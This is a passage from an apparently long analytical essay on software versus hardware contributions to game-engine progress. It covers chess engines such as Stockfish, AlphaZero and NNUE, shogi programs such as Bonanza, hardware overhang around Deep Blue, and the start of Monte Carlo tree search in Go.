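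Hyatt doubted that the 1995 program on its original hardware was really 1,100 points weaker, but expected the ratio of software to hardware gains to hold. It might not, because the 360 points for software come from a direct comparison, while the 800 for hardware come from multiplying one estimate by ten. If the true total was 900 points and all the error was in the hardware figure, software's share would be 40%. The comparison also covers only one program, so it leaves out ideas that rival programmers found and Hyatt didn't use.

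An analysis by Adamczewski (2022) arrived at much the same ratio. It compared chess engines at a fixed clock speed and found that hardware had been about twice as important as software, according to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022). But Lejeune (2025), in *The future of computer chess*, recalled a study that found the opposite ratio, attributing 1,200 points to software and 600 to hardware over 30 years.

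### Swapping programs and machines

Both methods infer what hardware contributed from past trends or from a typical value per doubling. A more direct approach is to run old and new engines on the same machine and see how much computing each needs to play equally well. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered a prize for such an experiment in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*

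Christiano asked how little computing the new engine needs to beat the old engine running on the hardware of its own time, and how much computing the old engine needs to match the new engine running on modern hardware. The answers can be very different. In Christiano's invented example, the new engine can win with 1% of the old hardware, but the old engine would need 10,000 times the new hardware to catch up. The compute-equivalent gain would then be 100 at the old level of play and 10,000 at the new one.

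The first answer measures how much better the new program is at the task the old one was built for. It may be too low, because programmers have had little reason to keep improving play on slow machines. The second answer also includes any gains from adapting engines to bigger computers.

Hippke, who ran the halving experiments on Stockfish 8, addressed the second question in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Hippke first matched a modern Stockfish against Rebel 6, a leading engine of the 1990s. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which showed that Rebel was weaker but not by how much.

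Hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish, going from 10 million to 78 million positions per second. So software contributed five doublings and hardware three, or 38% of the progress.

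Hippke calculated the shares in Elo instead and attributed 30 to 50% of the improvement to hardware. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points when given 8 times the computing power. Hippke divided this by the gap between the two versions, which was 379 points on CCRL and 631 in the Stockfish project's own tests. But neither gap includes any hardware progress. CCRL adjusts its time limits on different computers to match a reference machine, and Stockfish's developers test versions by playing them against each other under equal conditions.

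The 379 points therefore measure the software gain alone, and adding the 189 points from hardware gives a total of 568. Hardware contributed 33% of that total, not 50%. With the figure from Stockfish's own tests, the total is 820 and hardware's share is 23%, not 30%. The 32-fold result fits this reading. If three doublings are worth 189 points, five at the same rate are worth 315, which is fairly close to the 379 points that separate the versions on equal hardware.

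Hippke's experiment used only games of 30 seconds or less, and the results may differ for longer games. The comparison also leaves out the computing used to train the neural network that Stockfish 13 uses to evaluate positions.

Converting Elo into computing with a fixed formula cannot replace such a test. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) treats a lead of ΔE points as an efficiency gain of exp(ΔE/143), or about 99 points per doubling. By that formula, the gain from Stockfish 3 to 13 is 14-fold using the rating source that puts them 379 points apart, and 83-fold using the one that puts them 631 points apart. Hippke's measurement of 32 is between the two, but the choice of rating source alone changes the formula's result by a factor of six.

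A Stockfish developer's estimate for a slightly longer period gives software even more credit. According to the estimate, quoted in *Software vs hardware* (Uski, 2022), the best processors became about 10 times faster between 2010 and 2022, while software advances were worth a factor of about 400. Counted in doublings, hardware's share of the combined gain is 28%.

The answer to Christiano's first question reversed the ranking, putting hardware ahead of software. Hippke tested Fritz, the winner of the 1995 computer chess world championship, and Stockfish 8. Christiano concluded that Stockfish's methods would have cut the computing cost of winning that championship by a factor of about 50. Modern hardware would have cut it by a factor of well over 1,000. Counted in doublings, hardware therefore had at least 64% of the credit at the 1995 level of play. At the 2015 level, software mattered far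 more, because no practical amount of computing could make the old engine play that well.

Erdil and Besiroglu found the same problem in image recognition when methods are compared by how much computing they need to reach a target. Algorithms seem to matter little if the target is easy, because old methods can reach it with a moderate amount of computing, but they seem to explain almost everything if the target is hard, because old methods may never reach it. Changing the target altered one published estimate of the pace of algorithmic progress by a factor of about ten.

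| Estimate | Period | Hardware's share | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, slope times growth | 1957–2019 | 90% | Elo |
| Grace | four decades to 2013 | about 50% | Elo |
| VandeWettering, on Hyatt's Crafty tests | 1995–2010 | 69% | Elo |
| Martin | 2003–2016 | 45% | Elo |
| Uski, quoting a Stockfish developer | 2010–2022 | 28% | doublings |
| *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, recalculated | 2013–2021 | 33% | Elo |
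| The same experiment | 2013–2021 | 38% | doublings |

Hardware gets less credit in the later periods, probably not just because of how the credit was estimated. Posters in Uski's thread complained that processors had improved slowly in the 2010s, which they blamed on weak competition and Intel's long delay in moving to a new manufacturing process. *Estimating Idea Production* shows a clear break in Stockfish's efficiency in 2020, when the engine gained a neural evaluation.

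### Unused computing in the year of Deep Blue

In May 1997, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. It was the first computer to win a match against a reigning champion under standard time limits. It used 30 processors and 480 chips designed for chess, and it could examine about 200 million positions per second.

Specialists had disagreed about how strong deeper search could make a chess machine. As Regan recounts, a group led by Hans Berliner concluded in 1990 that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues, whose machine Deep Thought later developed into Deep Blue, predicted that deeper search would bring a rating of 3400. Regan estimates from the quality of Deep Blue's moves that it played the 1997 match at about 2850, give or take 190 points, which is between the two forecasts.

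In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke estimated that a better program, Stockfish 8, could have reached Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor introduced in 1994. A year later, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* used measurements of Stockfish's own speed on old machines instead of general processor benchmarks, and moved the date when desktop hardware was fast enough to 1997. PC engines didn't reach that level until around 2006. So for about nine or ten years, ordinary computers were fast enough to play at the world champion's level, but no program could yet do it on them.

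This is a clear case of unused compute, meaning available computing that a better method could turn into strength but current methods can't. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates the amount at a factor of 100 to 1,000. The gap is even larger with Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions per second, 2,500 times the roughly 80,000 per move that Stockfish 8 needed for a rating of 2850. These position counts aren't strictly comparable, because one program may do much more work on each position than another.

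Hippke's figures suggest that 1997 may even be too late. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish 8 at 6,200 positions per second, so it would have needed only about 13 seconds to examine 80,000 positions. Tournament players have around three minutes per move. But Hippke took the ratings from a pool of engines, where 2850 may not represent the same strength as 2850 among people. Hippke also warns that the match between speeds and years could be wrong by a factor of a few.

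If someone had obtained Stockfish 8 in 1997, PC chess would have jumped forward by about ten years, roughly the threshold AI Impacts sets for a "moderate" discontinuity. But no single clever idea would have let anyone write it then, because it combined many small improvements that its developers found by playing huge numbers of test games on later machines. Programmers actually learned to use the unused computing power gradually, and the Swedish list shows no jump close to ten years in that period. Unused computing power makes a sudden advance possible, but only if the missing improvements arrive together.

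Some better methods can't make good use of old hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that the neural engine Lc0 needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on an old processor. Some of Lc0's larger networks might not run on such machines. Someone who had the idea behind Lc0 in 1997 would have had much less unused computing to exploit on that year's machines.

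### The Swedish jump of 2008

AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in the Swedish list between 1984 and 2018. Even the credit for the four-year jump of 2008 is hard to divide between software and hardware, because a new leading program and a new test machine arrived together. Deep Rybka 3 overtook Rybka 2.3.1. According to Grace, the old machine had a 1200 MHz Athlon processor and 256 megabytes of memory, while its replacement had four processor cores running at 2.4 GHz, 2 gigabytes of memory and a 64-bit operating system.

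Grace separated the two causes by looking at CCRL and CEGT, two lists that hadn't changed their hardware. Both also show a large jump around the time Rybka 3 appeared, so the software gain was real. But the jump was bigger on the Swedish list, and the difference roughly matches the 120 points that the average program there gained from the new machine.

Hippke disagrees, and told a reader of *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* that the jump was an artifact of the Swedish list and that similar lists don't have it. Grace's evidence is stronger because it comes from archived copies of the other lists, and Hippke's description fits only the extra 120 points.

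The jump is much smaller without the 120 points from better hardware. At the usual 50 points a year, a result that comes one year after the previous record and is four years ahead of the trend is a gain of about 250 points. Subtracting 120 leaves 130 points, which is about a year and a half ahead of the trend. This correction goes somewhat too far, because the 50-point trend also includes gains from earlier hardware upgrades. Removing those too would make the trend slower and the remaining jump larger in comparison.

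The timing of the upgrade also exaggerated the jump. According to Hippke, the association was already using the 1200 MHz Athlon for its leading engine in 2005. Faster computers went on sale every year after that, but their effect appeared on the list all at once, when the association changed machines. Anyone who measures progress with a fixed test computer will see the same pattern of flat years followed by a step.

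Even the 120 points can't be credited to hardware alone. They are an average over many programs, and a program written for several processors would gain more from a four-core machine than a program that could use only one core. Some of Deep Rybka 3's lead on the Swedish list may therefore have required both the new program and the new computer.

### When new software needs new hardware

A percentage split assumes that the effects of software and hardware simply add up. Hippke and Christiano discussed a test that would show whether they do. It rates an old and a new engine on both an old and a new computer, giving four ratings. Nobody has yet published a complete set for a 1990s engine and a modern one, and Hippke's failed test of Rebel shows why the old engine on the new computer is hard to rate. But suppose the results were as follows:

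| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old engine | 2400 | 2800 |
| New engine | 2900 | 3500 |

The total gain is 1,100 points. If the owner upgrades the computer first, hardware adds 400 points and software then adds 700, so hardware's share is 36%. If the owner installs the new engine first, software adds 500 points and hardware then adds 600, so hardware's share is 55%. The difference comes from 200 points that appear only when the new engine runs on the new computer.

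For image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu handled this by averaging over every possible order of the changes, a method called the Shapley value. In this example, it gives hardware 500 points, or 45%. The average is a fair way to divide the credit if it has to be divided, but it splits the 200 joint points equally by rule and doesn't show what either upgrade would have achieved alone.

Many gains in chess came from software and hardware together. One example is bitboards, which store the positions of each kind of piece as 64 ones and zeros, one for each square. According to Regan, programmers had discussed the idea since the late 1950s, but it became clearly better than the alternatives only with 64-bit processors, which can handle a whole board in one operation. It then takes an engine two steps of the processor's clock to update the squares a rook can reach. Crediting this gain only to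 software from the 1950s or only to the new chips would leave out something essential.

Scale-dependent methods run on any machine but help much more on a fast one. A post in michiguel's thread *Hardware vs Software* gave the example of alpha-beta pruning, in reply to Hyatt's reported view that hardware deserved the credit for most of the progress. A plain search considers about 40 moves at each step, and alpha-beta reduces this to about 6 by skipping moves that can't affect the final choice. The saving grows with search depth, from a factor of (40/6)², or 44, at two half-moves to about 170 million at ten.

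Some new methods also work only on machines with enough memory. In the thread quoted by Hull, *harware vs software advances*, Uri Blass pointed out that some new programs might not run on old machines because the programs' tables are too large. The programmer Christopher Whittington, replying to Lejeune, therefore preferred to divide progress into three parts: better algorithms, faster hardware, and algorithms that larger memories made possible. Christiano similarly separates software that is better on any machine from software adapted to bigger machines.

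More recently, the same issue has come up with graphics cards. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022) reports that Lc0 was running on one when it led the Swedish list in May 2022. Lc0 is much weaker without such a card, but the card adds little to a chess computer unless it runs Lc0 or a similar program.

Faster hardware also helps programmers improve their software. Ed Schröder, who wrote Rebel, added mass testing to Whittington's list in the discussion with Lejeune. Christophe Theron, who wrote the engine Chess Tiger, used two slow Pentium PCs to run 800 fast test games a day on each of two settings. Schröder believes this kept Theron's engine on top for about two years. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, then adopted the idea with much better hardware. When an experiment runs two versions of Rybka on the same computer, the whole difference between them counts as software, even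 though Rajlich needed powerful machines to find the improvements.

If hardware stopped improving, that would also affect software progress, so a hardware share of 33% doesn't mean that engines would keep improving at 67% of their former pace. Programmers could still use any computing power that their current methods leave idle. But they would lose the gains from methods that need more powerful machines than anyone has built, and the number of games they could run to test new ideas would stop growing.

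## Search refinements and learned evaluation in chess and shogi

Estimates that attribute a third or two thirds of the progress in chess to "software" combine hundreds of tiny changes with a few large ones. Chess and shogi have long enough histories to distinguish the small changes from the large. In shogi, or Japanese chess, players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. Hoki and Kaneko (2014) note in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search* that this produces more legal moves than in chess and makes material count for less, so a shogi program depends more on its evaluation. Still, programmers in both games used the same kind of search for decades and borrowed each other's ideas.

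### Searching fewer moves

Both traditions use alpha-beta search, which gets the same result as a full search while skipping moves that can't affect the final choice. Suppose White has fully examined one move and found it worth +0.5. White then tries a second move, and the first reply examined for Black leads to a position worth −1. Black may have an even better reply, so the second move is worth −1 at most, and the engine drops it without examining Black's other 30 or so replies. To do this, the engine keeps track of the score each side can already force, and these two bounds are called alpha and beta. If it always tries the best moves first, it can look roughly twice as far ahead for the same work.

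Null-move pruning saves more work but can cause errors. Say the engine reaches a position that looks so good for White that Black would have avoided it earlier. To check this quickly, the engine lets White pass, which the rules forbid, and then searches a few half-moves less deeply than usual. If White's score is still above the bound, the engine assumes that a real move would be at least as good and stops searching the position. This assumption fails in positions where every legal move makes things worse, so chess engines usually switch the technique off in endings with few pieces.

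With late-move reductions, the engine sorts moves by how promising they look, searches the first few to full depth and searches the rest less deeply. If a later move scores better than expected, the engine searches it again at full depth. When each extra half-move of depth doubles the work, searching a move two half-moves less deeply takes a quarter of the work. The shogi program Bonanza uses both techniques, and Hoki and Kaneko cite chess programmers for them.

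Unlike alpha-beta, these shortcuts can make an engine overlook a good move. They help only if the extra depth outweighs the oversights, which depends on details such as how much to reduce the search and for which moves. Programmers settle these by running test games.

### Patches worth a point or two

Stockfish's developers test proposed changes, or patches, with Fishtest, which runs on computers lent by volunteers. The patched version plays the current one. They play each opening twice, swapping colors, so that neither benefits from a lopsided position. As results come in, Fishtest calculates how much more likely they would be if the patch added, say, 2 Elo points than if it added nothing. It accepts the patch once this ratio reaches about 19 to 1 and rejects it at 1 to 19. A patch that passes in fast games usually has to pass again in slower ones.

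Such small gains take many games to detect. Two Elo points raise the expected score by only 0.3 percentage points. If 60% of games are drawn, the standard deviation of a single result is about 0.32 points, so the gain exceeds two standard errors only after about 48,000 games. According to Stockfish's announcement of version 11 in January 2020, Fishtest at its busiest had 17,466 processor cores playing 25,600 games a minute, enough to play 48,000 games in about two minutes.

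Version 11 was 50 points stronger than version 10. The developers had made hundreds of improvements in between, so each was worth well under one point on average. Many small gains add up to steady progress because unusually large and small ones largely offset each other. If a project accepts 40 patches a year, worth 1.25 points on average with a standard deviation of 1, the yearly total will average 50 points with a standard deviation of about 6. A year with one extra idea worth 100 points would stand out.

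Small changes can still add up to far more than any single breakthrough. A poster in Lejeune's thread described a match between Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, and a version of Stockfish from April 2020 that still had a handwritten evaluation. Both ran on the same hardware, and Stockfish won by a wide margin even though Fruit had 1,000 times as much time. That implies a compute-equivalent gain of more than 1,000-fold in 15 years, without neural networks. The test doesn't show how evenly the gain arrived, and the very fast games may have favored Stockfish.

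### Bonanza learns from expert games

Shogi programs went through a large change in method much earlier. Kunihito Hoki began writing Bonanza in 2004, and it won the World Computer Shogi Championship in 2006. Bonanza learned its evaluation weights from records of expert games, while programmers had tuned most rivals' evaluations by hand.

The learning procedure, which Hoki and Kaneko describe in its later form, tries to make the program prefer the moves that experts played. For each position in the records, the program runs a shallow search on every legal move and compares the expert's move with each alternative. Each comparison adds a penalty of

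T(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(ax))

where x is the score of the expert's move minus that of the alternative, and a is 0.0273. If the expert's move scores 100 higher, roughly the value of a pawn, the penalty is about 0.06. If it scores 100 lower, the penalty is about 0.94. The program works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the total penalty and moves the weight one small step in that direction. After a number of such steps it searches all the positions again, since the new weights may lead to different lines of play.

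The smooth penalty matters because a simple count of disagreements would change in sudden steps and give the program no direction for adjusting its weights. Earlier methods for chess had also been unstable with many weights, and one well-known version had adjusted fewer than 200. Bonanza's evaluation eventually had more than 40 million weights, most of which score a combination of a king and two other pieces, each on a particular square. An extra penalty on large weights kept the program from memorizing its examples by leaving 96% of all the weights at zero.

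Hoki and Kaneko trained this version on about 47,600 games, which gave 4.5 million expert moves and 368 million comparisons. Training took about a week on one workstation. To measure the effect on strength, they tested against GPS Shogi, a program with a mostly hand-tuned evaluation, and let each side search 400,000 positions per move. A simpler version of the learned evaluation, which used only piece values and pairs of a king and another piece, went from winning 11% of its games to winning 59% during training, a gain of 410 Elo points. A version that also used combinations of a king and two pieces won about 80% of its games against the version without them at equal search depth.

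The quality of the training games mattered too. Versions trained on amateur games won between 33% and 43% of their matches against a version trained on expert games.

The championship results changed more gradually than these numbers suggest. Bonanza won in 2006, then finished fourth, third and fifth in the next three years. YSS won in 2007 and Gekisashi in 2008, both without Bonanza's kind of learning. But by 2009, all top five programs used the method or something influenced by it. GPS Shogi switched to a variant that year and won. Rivals could catch up quickly because Hoki had published a description of the method in 2006 and released the source code in 2009.

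Hardware also played a part, and the championship doesn't restrict it. The 2011 winner, Bonkras, was built on Bonanza's code and spread its search over several computers, according to Fujitsu (2012), which employed Bonkras's developer. The win reflected both a learned evaluation and more computing power for choosing each move.

### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which started with only the rules, whereas Bonanza had learned from people. AlphaZero used a neural network that guides a tree search and learns from self-play, almost the same method that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had used in Go and that Jones later used in Hex. It had no expert games, handwritten evaluation or alpha-beta search, so it replaced nearly everything that chess programmers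 had refined for decades.

DeepMind used a great deal of compute to train AlphaZero: 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips (TPUs) played the training games, and 64 newer TPUs trained the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, which became the headline figure, but four hours on 5,000 chips equals more than two years on one. During matches, it ran on four TPUs.

In 100 games against Stockfish 8, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, a score of 64%, or a lead of about 100 Elo points. In shogi it played 100 games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, winning 90, drawing 2 and losing 8, a lead of about 400 points. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, and Stockfish about 70 million.

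Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to the conditions. Stockfish 8 was a year old, had no opening book, and had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already searched, which he considered far too little for 64 parallel threads. Both programs also had one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time for difficult decisions as it normally would.

DeepMind answered most of these objections in a longer paper in 2018. Stockfish 8 got 32 gigabytes of memory and normal tournament time limits, and AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000, lost 6 and drew the rest. That is a clear win, though a score of 57% amounts to a lead of only about 50 Elo points. AlphaZero also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. There was still no neutral way to compare four TPUs with a few dozen processor cores, but AlphaZero won even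 when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

By ratings alone, AlphaZero was only a small jump in chess. Stockfish's developers put version 11 at 150 points above the version that lost to AlphaZero. Stockfish gained those points in a little over three years, from late 2016 to early 2020, or about 47 points a year. AlphaZero's 100-point lead over a 13-month-old engine put it about one year ahead of that trend. No earlier engine had reached the top in hours of training instead of years of development.

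AlphaZero's shogi result looks more abrupt, but other programmers couldn't reproduce it on ordinary machines. Although shogi programmers had already tried similar networks on graphics cards, Nasu (2018) noted in *EUNN* that by March 2018 only AlphaZero, with its special hardware, had matched the top engines.

Volunteers built Leela Chess Zero to reproduce AlphaZero with open code and donated computing. In the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) season that began in November 2018, it reached the final and lost to Stockfish by 10 wins to 9, with 81 draws, according to a table in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela won the next season. Stockfish's older method and Leela's newer one were nearly equal in strength for about two years.

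### A neural network for ordinary processors

Yu Nasu, a shogi programmer, designed NNUE (an efficiently updatable neural network) to replace only the evaluation and keep the alpha-beta search. Most shogi engines at the time used evaluations like Bonanza's, which add up a weight for each arrangement of pieces. Such a sum is fast to compute but can't directly represent that an arrangement is useful in one situation and worthless in another. A neural network can, but the large ones were slow and needed graphics cards, which are efficient only when they evaluate many positions together. Alpha-beta search needs its evaluations one at a time, because each result affects which position it looks at next.

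Nasu's network has 125,388 inputs, each either on or off. Each input represents one combination of a king's square and another piece's type, owner and location. The first layer adds up one column of 256 weights for every input that is on, giving 256 numbers. The network does this twice, once from each player's point of view, and passes the 512 results through two layers of 32 units to produce a single score.

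The engine rarely has to calculate the first layer from scratch, because a move changes only a few inputs. If v(p) is the layer's result for the old position, the result for the new one is

v(q) = v(p) − (columns for inputs switched off) + (columns for inputs switched on)

When a piece other than a king moves without capturing, one input switches off and one switches on for each player. The engine adds or subtracts four columns, which takes 4 × 256 = 1,024 operations. Shogi has 38 pieces besides the kings, so calculating both players' results from scratch would take 2 × 38 × 256 = 19,456 operations, or 19 times as many. The update saves less work when a king moves, because all the inputs tied to that king change.

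The first layer holds about 32 million weights, more than 99.9% of the total, so the trick applies to nearly the whole network. Nasu stored the remaining layers' roughly 17,000 weights as 8-bit integers, which an ordinary processor can multiply 32 at a time. He chose the layer sizes so that the engine would search as many positions per second as with the older kind of evaluation.

A group of programmers then ported NNUE to Stockfish, whose developers adopted it on August 6, 2020. They trained the network to predict the scores that Stockfish gave to millions of positions after a moderately deep search. Chess engines already had a faster handwritten evaluation, so the network did slow Stockfish down. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reported that the new version searched about half as many positions per second. Its more accurate evaluations more than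 made up for the lost speed.

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* gives the results of two matches between the neural and the handwritten evaluation. With one processor thread and about 10 seconds per game, the network gained 92.8 Elo points over 60,000 games. With eight threads and twice the time, it gained 89.5 points over 40,000 games. The network won 2.8 games for every loss in the faster match and 4.8 in the slower one, but more draws in the slower match kept the Elo gain from rising. When the only difference between two engines is search time, longer games usually bring that ratio down, so the network's advantage seems to have held up well with more computing.

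People outside the project found similar gains. The forum thread *SPCC* reports a tester's 1,000-game match from July 2020, in which an early NNUE build performed 112 Elo points better than Stockfish 11. Stockfish 12, released that September, was about 130 points stronger than version 11. Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that Chess.com's tests confirmed this estimate.

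Small patches added to that total almost at once. According to the wiki page *Stockfish NNUE*, one patch in August added about 20 points by using the network only when material was fairly balanced and the faster handwritten evaluation otherwise. Another patch, three days after the network was adopted, adjusted that choice according to the number of pawns (NextChessMove, *Dev Builds » 20200809-1926*, 2020).

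### Neural evaluation in the long-run ratings

A chart of Stockfish's own tests on the Chessprogramming wiki, based on matches of 40,000 games, shows a sharp rise after the arrival of NNUE. Stockfish gained 130 points in less than eight months, which would have taken about 2.8 years at the earlier pace of 47 points a year. The jump is therefore about two years of progress, less than the four years AI Impacts found for the Swedish list in 2008 and far below its ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity. A poster in the *SPCC* thread similarly guessed at the time that Stockfish would have needed about three years to catch up without the network.

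| Stockfish version | Released | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | January 2020 | 50 over version 10 |
| 12 (first with NNUE) | September 2020 | about 130 over version 11 |
| 16 | June 2023 | up to 50 over version 15 |
| 17 | September 2024 | up to 46 over version 16 |
| 18 | January 2026 | up to 46 over version 17 |
| 19 | September 2026 | up to 44 over version 18 |

After the jump, progress returned to roughly its old pace. The gains from version 16 to 19 add up to at most 136 points in a little over three years, or 43 a year. These figures come from self-tests, and the newer tests may use openings that widen the gaps, so the comparison with the earlier 47 points a year is only approximate.

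The Swedish list doesn't show the jump. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the list's top rating as 2902 in 2006, 3529 in 2019 and 3558 in July 2020, just before Stockfish adopted NNUE. The average gain from 2006 to 2019 was 48 points a year. By the end of 2023 the top rating was 3586, a rise of 28 points in nearly three and a half years. Charts that use these ratings, such as the one from Our World in Data, therefore make the neural era look like a slowdown.

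Draws are probably the main reason, since they reduce the rating differences between the best engines. Another reason is that Leela, which already used a neural network, led the list in 2023, so a large improvement in Stockfish would first have closed the gap to Leela or other rivals. Stockfish's scores against Leela in the TCEC finals also changed little, from 53.5% in the last final before NNUE to 54.5% in the next and 53% in the one after that. Leela was improving too, and draws made up 61% to 78% of these games.

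The network also came to contribute more than it did when it was introduced. When Stockfish's developers removed the handwritten evaluation in August 2023, it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to the project's documentation as quoted in Lichess' *SF wiki exploration*. The gap had more than doubled in three years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the old evaluation, because by then the developers had stopped improving it and had tuned the search to suit the network.

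Some of the steady progress since 2020 also came from more training compute. The first network learned from millions of positions. For version 19, Stockfish's developers used hundreds of billions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. Stockfish thus benefits from AlphaZero's approach without needing a graphics card during play. The developers estimate that moving from Stockfish 14 to 17 let users analyze games at least six times faster at about the same quality. That is a compute-equivalent gain of at least 6 in just over three years, measured in move-time compute.

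### Shogi ratings up to 2026

Recent progress is easier to see in shogi than in chess, because top shogi programs draw far less often. Even so, according to Takizawa's *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May 2024)*, draws in the championship finals rose from less than 1% in the mid-2010s to 10% in the five events up to 2024.

Nasu's NNUE program was due to debut at the championship in 2018, but it was not among the top three. Dlshogi, a deep-learning program that runs on graphics cards, won in 2022 and 2023, and a program using NNUE won in 2024. Takizawa's table lists eight different winners in 11 events from 2014 to 2024. In May 2026, a program by Yuhei Omori, an engineer at the Japanese AI company HEROZ, won the title and dlshogi came third, according to AI News NQ Analysis' *HEROZ Shogi AI 'Hyocho' Wins 36th World Computer Shogi Championship* (2026). Each program played only seven games in the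 2024 final, and there was no limit on hardware, so these results are weak evidence of the size of any advance.

The Floodgate server gives better measurements. It opened in February 2008 and arranges games between programs every half hour, day and night (Moriwaki and Kaneko, 2008, *自動対戦サーバ「Floodgate」*). In June 2026, a test version of the engine Suisho 11 was rated 4319 there, with 157 wins and 17 losses. A month later, a program whose name identifies it as the 2019 championship version of Qhapaq was rated 3853. The difference of 466 points averages about 67 a year over seven years.

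Better software doesn't explain all of that, since the account names suggest that Suisho had 16 threads and Qhapaq 8 cores. But another entry, apparently Suisho 11 on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, was rated 3731. By the Elo formula, it would score about 33% against the 2019 program. Seven years of software progress had made up for much of the Raspberry Pi's disadvantage against a desktop processor.

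### The strongest chess engines of late 2026

Stockfish won its twelfth TCEC title in a row in 2026. It beat the runner-up, a relative newcomer called Reckless, by 59 to 41, according to Chessdom. Stockfish 19 was released on September 5. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), published that day, includes two rating lists for chess with shuffled starting positions, and version 18 was still the newest Stockfish rated on them. Version 18 led Reckless 0.9.0 by 7 points on one list and trailed it by 8 on the other, with error margins of 5 to 9 points. The ten best engines were within about 60 points of each other on both lists.

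The field is close partly because good ideas spread quickly between engines. PlentyChess introduced a network design with inputs for the threats between pieces, which Stockfish, Reckless and others then adopted, as PlentyChess's developer reported in *New engine releases & news H1 2026* (2026). Most other gains remain small. In *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (Rucsandescu and Uski, 2025), a poster greeted a single patch worth up to 11 points as notable news. The patch lets parallel search threads share information about errors in the evaluation.

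## Monte Carlo search and neural networks in Go

Go programmers never managed to write a good evaluation function by hand. In 2006 they began using a tree search that evaluates positions by playing them out to the end, largely at random. Between 2015 and 2017 DeepMind trained neural networks to evaluate positions. From 2006 to 2017, Go programs rose from amateur level to far beyond the best professionals. Chess programmers could write a usable evaluation function by hand, so replacing it with a neural network in 2020 brought only about two years' worth of progress at once.

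### Why faster machines stopped helping

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 board, each trying to control more of it than the other. They capture stones by surrounding them. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) estimates that a typical position offers about 250 legal moves and that a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. These figures imply roughly 10^360 possible games of Go and 10^123 of chess.

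Evaluating positions was a harder problem in Go than the size of the game, which alone wouldn't have ruled out the methods of chess, since chess engines also skip nearly all possible lines of play. A chess engine that only counts pieces is already roughly right about who is ahead. In Go all stones are worth the same, so a program has to judge whether a group of stones will survive and who will end up with the space around it, which can take dozens of moves to settle. A program that misjudges such positions gains little by looking a few moves further ahead, because it misjudges the resulting positions too.

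According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors did little to strengthen Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, while chess programs used them to search deeper. Go programs therefore had spare computing power that a better method could turn into strength.

### Monte Carlo tree search

The new method relies on playouts, which are very fast games played from the current position to the end, with both sides choosing moves at random or by simple rules. The program counts the score when each game is over, so it doesn't need a way to judge unfinished positions. If White wins 70% of the playouts from a position, that position is probably good for White.

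Programmers had tried playouts in Go before 2006, with weak amateur results. Rémi Coulom, and separately Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, then combined them with a search tree that directs most of the playouts to the most promising moves. Monte Carlo tree search repeats four steps thousands of times per move:

1. Select. Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising move at each step until it reaches the edge of the tree it has built so far.
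2. Expand. It adds a new position to the tree.
3. Play out. It plays a fast game from there to the end.
4. Update. It records the result at every position it passed through on the way.

In the first step, the program has to balance moves that have done well against moves it has hardly tried. The usual rule in 2006 was to choose the move with the highest value of

w/n + c·√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of playouts that began with the move, w is how many of them it won, N is the total for all moves in the position, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1 and move A has won 48 of 80 playouts, while move B has won 8 of 20. A scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B scores 0.40 + 0.48 = 0.88, so the program tries B next, even though B has done worse. If B loses the next two playouts, its score drops to 0.82 and the program returns to A. When time runs out, the program usually plays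 the move it has tried most often.

More computing now reliably made a Go program stronger. Extra playouts make the tree deeper and its averages more accurate, and many processors can share the work. Grace cites experiments on three such programs in which doubling the playouts added around 100 Elo points each time, though the gain shrank as the programs got stronger. Better programming still mattered. MoGo, one of the best programs of 2008, needed only 64 playouts per move to match a weaker program, FatMan, that used 1,024.

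### A noisy record of ranks

Go players measure strength in ranks. Beginners start around 30 kyu and work down to 1 kyu, after which amateur ranks rise from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale. Among amateurs, a difference of one rank corresponds to a handicap of about one extra stone on the board for the weaker player at the start.

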